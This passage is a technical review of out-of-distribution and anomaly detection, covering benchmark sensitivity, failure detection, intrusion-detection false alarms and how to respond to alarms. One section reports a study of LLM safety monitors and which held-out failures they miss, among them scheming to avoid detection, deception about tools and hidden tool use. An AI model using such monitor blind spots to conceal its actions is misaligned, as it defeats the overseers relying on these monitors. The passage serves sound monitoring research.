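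### How much results depend on the test

Even with honest tuning, an AUROC applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) reports AUROCs from about 0.57 to 1.00 for the ODIN detector, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 150 different OOD collections. A researcher could therefore make the detector look almost useless or perfect by choosing the collection.

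Popular tests have also become too easy to separate good detectors from better ones, so Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built harder ones in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. One of them, ImageNet-X, divides ImageNet's 1,000 categories in half so that close relatives fall on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians are normal and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. Two further tests use wildlife camera photographs and satellite images, and also treat some categories as normal and the rest as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for nine detectors based on CLIP, and separately for two of them, NegLabel and NegPrompt.

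| Test | Range for nine detectors | NegLabel | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common OOD collections | 0.904–0.948 | 0.948 | 0.927 |
| ImageNet-X | 0.674–0.810 | 0.722 | 0.810 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.576–0.787 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| Satellite images | 0.514–0.564 | 0.537 | 0.563 |

NegLabel was the best detector on the common collections but eighth of nine on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt was the best on ImageNet-X and the worst on the wildlife photographs. The CLIP classifiers labelled only 20% to 40% of the normal satellite images correctly, so the satellite results reflect CLIP's limits more than the detectors'. A detector can't be expected to flag an unfamiliar kind of building if the network mislabels most of the familiar ones.

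How the network was trained also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight OOD collections ranged from categories close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at detecting OOD inputs, though researchers often assume it is. Here, average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached the standard network's 76.2%, then declined slightly. The decline was too weak (a rank correlation of −0.08) to show that higher accuracy harms detection, but builders can't rely on higher accuracy to improve it. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of the network's logits and make normal and OOD inputs overlap more.

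The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations, had the best average rank, but this was only about fifth of 21. It did very well on some networks and was mediocre on others. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, ranked slightly lower on average but was more consistent.

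Krumpl and colleagues suggest using the leading methods from established benchmarks if the network had standard training. For networks with newer or customised training, they recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance or GRAM. They tuned the detectors on a validation set that included out-of-distribution images, so builders without such images may get worse results. The main study also covers only one network design. Still, the results are a good reason to test a detector on the exact network it will protect, since published rankings may come from networks trained differently.

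### A protocol for builders

1. Estimate how many inputs will arrive each day and how many alarms staff can check. If there are a million inputs and staff can check 50 false alarms, the false alarm rate can be at most 1 in 20,000.
2. Divide the normal data into sets for fitting, calibration and testing. Keep all the images from one patient, or all the frames from one video, in the same set, because near-copies in different sets make the detector look more reliable than it is.
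3. Choose the score and its settings using omitted categories or one group of OOD examples. Then stop changing them.
4. Set the threshold from the calibration set, and check that the set is large enough for the false alarm rate from step 1.
5. Test once, on the network that will be in use, with kinds of OOD input that played no part in step 3. Include inputs that closely resemble normal ones, very simple inputs, and harmless changes that should not raise an alarm.
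6. Report the share of bad inputs caught and the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, separately for each group of users or patients. For a stream, add the average delay. Give the number of test inputs too: if the detector catches all of 20 bad inputs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%.
7. After launch, have someone check a random sample of inputs regularly, including ones that raised no alarm. If the false alarm rate has moved, recalibrate on inputs that a person has confirmed as normal. Recalibrating on unchecked recent data could teach the detector to accept a slow fault.

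## Whether an alarm means the input is harmful

Even a detector that stays within its set false alarm rate only identifies unusual inputs, but the person who gets the alarm usually wants to know whether letting the input through would cause harm.

### Four kinds of input

Harm can mean that the model gets the input wrong, or that the input is hostile or a sign of danger. The table gives an example of each combination.

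| Kind of input | Harm as a wrong answer | Harm as hostility or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual and harmful | A knee X-ray that a chest classifier labels as lung disease | Near-gibberish that makes a chatbot answer a request it should refuse |
| Unusual and harmless | A foreign street scene that a car's network reads correctly | A polite question in a language rare in the training data |
| Usual and harmful | A typical chest X-ray that the classifier misreads | A harmful request in fluent English |
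| Usual and harmless | A typical chest X-ray that the classifier reads correctly | A polite question in fluent English |

A surprise score depends only on how unusual an input is, so equally surprising inputs are treated the same even if only one is harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and that 40 of the unusual inputs and 60 of the usual ones are harmful. A perfect detector of unusual inputs raises 100 alarms, 60 of them for harmless inputs, and catches only 40 of the 100 harmful inputs. Measuring surprise better can't change these figures, because they depend on the overlap between unusual and harmful inputs.

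### When harm means a wrong answer

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that OOD detection is the wrong target for a safety monitor. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A good monitor rejects whatever lies outside this set. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so they need different monitors, even though the same inputs are OOD for both.

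A network can still correctly classify photographs that have been brightened enough for a detector to flag them. One network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When the photographs were brightened by factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38%. No obvious factor marks where the photographs become out-of-distribution. If a detector flagged every photograph at factor 3, more than half of its alarms would be for photographs the network classified correctly.

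Guérin and colleagues then asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake. They tested it with 27 OOD collections and two network designs. In the tests with unknown categories, where every answer to an OOD image has to be wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and on adversarial attacks, which are images changed slightly to fool the network. All the missed errors were on in-distribution images.

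The perfect detector could miss a far larger share of errors in everyday use, because benchmarks contain many more OOD images than most systems receive. Suppose 1% of the images sent to the CIFAR-10 network show unknown categories. Out of 10,000 images, the network gets those 100 wrong, along with about 6.3% of the other 9,900, or 624. The perfect detector catches 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%.

Classifiers can also get familiar inputs wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers on wildlife camera photographs. On new photographs from the same source, one was right 76% of the time and the other 62%. An ideal OOD detector would accept all of these photographs, including the 24% or 38% that the classifier got wrong.

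*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, repeats the argument that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for model errors. It also loosens the definition of a model's scope from inputs it answers correctly to inputs it answers with acceptable accuracy. This suits landing, where an estimate of the runway's position can be slightly off and still be safe.

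OOD detection has an advantage over measuring errors because it doesn't require inputs with known correct answers, which a builder doesn't have for conditions that nobody thought to test. When no available label is right, as with the knee X-ray, detecting an OOD input also detects a wrong prediction.

### Ranking scores by the errors they prevent

Jaeger and colleagues compared how well scores detect failures, meaning wrong answers whatever their cause. Their metric is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they rank inputs from most to least trusted, accept them one at a time, record the error rate among the accepted inputs after each one, and average these rates.

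Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong. If the wrong answer ranks third, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC, their average, is about 0.146. If it ranks last, the AURC is about 0.063. Lower is better, and the AURC falls both when wrong answers rank later and when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

None of the published methods tested beat the classifier's own softmax probability across the whole range of failures. The table shows the AURC, as a percentage, for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the normal data.

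| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New categories from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New categories from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance was better only on two of the three tests with new categories. A builder who chose a detector based on those two tests would let through more errors on familiar images and on unseen varieties of known groups, which may be far more common in practice.

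The softmax score also loses information through rounding, which is easy to fix. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities very close to 1, such as 0.99999999, round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for distinguishing a vision transformer's right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 to 0.949. This change is worth trying before building a separate detector.

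Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 scores by AURC and a close variant. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities again found errors on familiar images best. On unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network and on how different the images were. For a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did well on images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the representation did better on more distant ones. For a vision transformer, the best scores were mostly reconstruction and residual scores.

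Their tests on unfamiliar images excluded familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging those did not improve a score's measured performance. A builder who wants to catch both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones probably needs two scores, such as softmax probability and a distance, with both thresholds tightened to limit false alarms.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use eight measurements of a network's representation to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit it. On a second convolutional design, the best score on each shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score did. But each shortlist still held about 8 of the 22 scores, and the method worked poorly for vision transformers.

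Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the monitor may help a little. Guérin and colleagues tested a monitor that draws the smallest box around each category's training representations and flags anything outside it. A few misclassified images can stretch the box a long way. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of alarms were real errors either way.

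### When harm means an attack

The practice of treating unusual behaviour as a sign of hostility has its longest history in network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson described the difference between an anomaly and an attack. A detector may show that a computer is sending far more data than usual, but somebody still has to find out whether an intruder is stealing files or a colleague has set up a new backup.

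Anomaly detection remains attractive here because labelled attacks are scarce and arrive late, as *GESR* (2026) points out. According to *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025), anomaly detectors catch new attacks as well as known ones, but their false positive rates are too high for practical use.

Recent results from a large technology company show that an alarm does not always mean an attack. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors that learn normal activity from a computer's system logs, such as which programs open which files. On computers whose activity changed often, three of the five had false positive rates above 23% with no attack present. On two real attacks, the detectors' average AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.57, although the best detector for each attack exceeded 0.92.

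Real users do many more new things than the people in the standard test data. In one of those datasets, fewer than 20% of log entries were unfamiliar for over 96% of programs. On a real computer, this was true for only about 65% of programs, and about a fifth produced only unfamiliar entries. Xiao and colleagues developed a correction that cut the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, which is still high for a detector that runs all day.

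The researchers also found that attacks can look normal to a detector when its training data contains similar activity. Some intruders had entered before anyone installed the detector, so its training data could include their activity as normal. When the researchers trained the detectors on data from a busier computer, most caught a smaller share of the malicious activity, because the normal data contained downloads and network connections like the attacker's.

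*Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (Ha, Beuster and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of mistake in one factory network. The study used classifiers trained on labelled attacks instead of surprise scores, but the difficulty is the same. Because the traffic was encrypted, the classifiers could use only features such as its size and timing, measured in five-second windows. When devices harmlessly dropped off the network and rejoined, the false positive rate rose from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%. A ten-minute recording would then contain about ten or eleven false alarms instead of four to six.

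At the highest attack intensity, the best of these classifiers for each of four attack types caught 83% to 91% of the attack windows. When the attacks resembled normal traffic more closely, this fell to between 32% and 45% for three of the types and 67% for the fourth. The false alarms often came during or just after a reconnection, which the network records separately. An operator could check those records before treating an alarm as an attack, though an intruder might time an attack for a reconnection.

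### What security alerts turn out to be

Security staff who investigate alerts can say what caused them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts raised at a supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where the system correctly matched a suspicious event that had a legitimate explanation.

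These alerts came from written rules, so the figures don't measure how well surprise scores work. They do show that an alert can correctly identify an event and still need no action, even when an expert has described in advance what to look for. The share counted as harmful also depends on how harm is defined, since a failed attack is hostile but does no damage.

The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, which is more than 2,600 for each of the nine people on its security team even on the quietest days, although an automatic system has blocked some of the traffic since 2020. Yet four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. In another, an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database and downloaded files within two minutes. Most of the resulting alerts came from the attacker's later actions, which included 1,069 attempts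 to log in to other machines.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that security staff also attributed most false positives to legitimate behaviour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) likewise observes that false positives in working systems are rarely random and mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. This matters for the threshold because random noise averages out over time, but a weekly maintenance job will set off the same alarm every week.

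An adversary who knows how a detector works can also try to make harmful inputs look ordinary, as *BARS* (2026) acknowledges for network traffic.

### When normal means free of harm

In some tasks, the builder defines normal inputs as those without the harm. For example, a factory can train a detector only on parts that passed inspection, so a scratch or a missing screw is both unusual and a defect. An unusual input is then almost always harmful, provided the training parts cover all the acceptable variation.

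Ding and colleagues tested the medical equivalent on small images of tissue. They fitted detectors to images without tumours and treated images with tumours as OOD. Two of their three encoders, UNI and Pathology-SSL, were trained on tissue images, and the third, DINO, on everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC, with the FPR95 in brackets.

| Score | UNI | Pathology-SSL | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
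| Diffusion likelihood | 0.894 (45%) | 0.815 (69%) | 0.613 (97%) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.884 (51%) | 0.853 (55%) | 0.608 (98%) |
| Residual | 0.891 (48%) | 0.758 (87%) | 0.611 (98%) |

With the best combination, a threshold that accepts 95% of tumour-free images also accepts 45% of images with tumours. This is useful for a method that uses no labelled tumours, but the detector misses far too many tumours to clear patients on its own. With DINO, the detector did little better than flagging images at random, so defining the normal class well doesn't help if the encoder doesn't capture the relevant differences.

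The test also contains no unusual but harmless images. In a hospital, a fold in the tissue or a new stain could raise an alarm too.

### Threats that nobody foresaw

The main reply to this evidence is that surprise can be measured without examples of the threat, and nobody can label examples of a failure that hasn't happened yet. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on language models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

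They trained a safety classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of the training set. They then added a surprise score to the classifier's score:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ · S_surprise(x)

The combined monitor's surprise score is the average of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. The weight λ is the largest that didn't reduce detection of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so choosing it required no examples of the new kinds. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that the monitor caught when it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

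| Failure left out of training | Classifier alone | With both surprise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

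Surprise scores greatly improved the detection of jailbreaks and took little compute. With them, a monitor built on a model of 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a classifier about 20 times its size. Training the classifier on more kinds of failure helped it detect some failures other than jailbreaks, but not reliably.

However, the combined monitor missed nearly all of the last three kinds, including insecure code, which Feng and colleagues had chosen as an especially unfamiliar case. In the conversations about tools, only a few words are out of place, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. A failure can therefore be new to the developers without getting a high score from the detector.

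The surprise scores also raised many more alarms on harmless conversations from outside the training set. The researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, and the classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, 10.9% were flagged, and with Mahalanobis distance added instead, 98.4% were, although the threshold still allowed only 1% of familiar safe conversations to raise an alarm.

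Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis distance cut the 98.4% to 7.6%. Overall detection of the seven failures stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging because harmless novelties tend to recur, and a developer can add each kind to the normal data once somebody has checked it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the corrected monitor would still catch harmful requests written in Swahili, since the added examples may have made those less surprising too.

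The evidence therefore justifies adding surprise to a classifier to catch unforeseen threats, but not replacing the classifier with it. Surprise improved detection of four of the seven kinds of threat by 7 to 24 percentage points and barely changed detection of the other three.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

The right response depends on the chance q that a flagged input is harmful and on the cost of a mistaken alarm. For illustration, suppose that letting a harmful input through costs 1,000, refusing a harmless one costs 20, and having a person check an input costs 5. Assume the person is always right, and that a second classifier misses 10% of harmful flagged inputs and refuses 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the average cost per alarm, ignoring the small cost of running the classifier.

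| Chance that a flagged input is harmful | Log it and let it through | Second classifier | Defer to a person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 500.0 | 50.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 900.0 | 90.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With these figures, logging has the lowest expected loss when q is below about 0.1%, the second classifier from there to about 4%, human review from 4% to 75%, and refusal above 75%. Harmful inputs are usually rare, so q is often low even with a good detector, and automatic refusal will seldom be the best choice.

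Refusing an input makes sense when a false alarm does little harm or the model has no valid answer to give. A chest X-ray classifier can refuse a suspected knee image if staff can easily override the refusal. But a chatbot that refused every surprising prompt would shut out many of the people who write in less common languages.

Letting a person decide whether an alarm means the input is harmful works only while people have time to check properly. When there are too many alarms, they spend less time on each one, and we can no longer assume their judgments are right. Staff can keep their workload fixed by checking only the highest-ranked alarms, but some harmful inputs will then go unchecked.

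A second classifier can remove many of the alarms raised by harmless inputs. *UNAD+* (2026) uses an anomaly detector to label network traffic as normal or hostile, trains a second classifier on those labels, and reports fewer false positives. The second classifier may learn the detector's mistakes, so a sample of the labels needs checking.

If the system blocks an input only when both the detector and the classifier flag it, it can't block anything the classifier misses, which defeats the purpose of using surprise to catch unforeseen threats. Feng and colleagues avoid this by adding the two scores, so a high enough value of either can raise an alarm. A builder could also use the classifier to resolve alarms about inputs it recognises, and send a person those that remain highly surprising.

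Logging works for alarms that are too unreliable to interrupt anyone. A security centre described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) only logs alarms from about 9,000 of its 290,000 detection rules because those rules raise so many false alarms. Its analysts use the logged alarms only when searching for threats or as supporting evidence for another alert. Logging can't prevent immediate harm, so it is a poor choice for a vehicle or a medical device. But someone can later check a random sample of the logged alarms to estimate q, which the builder needs to choose among the other responses.
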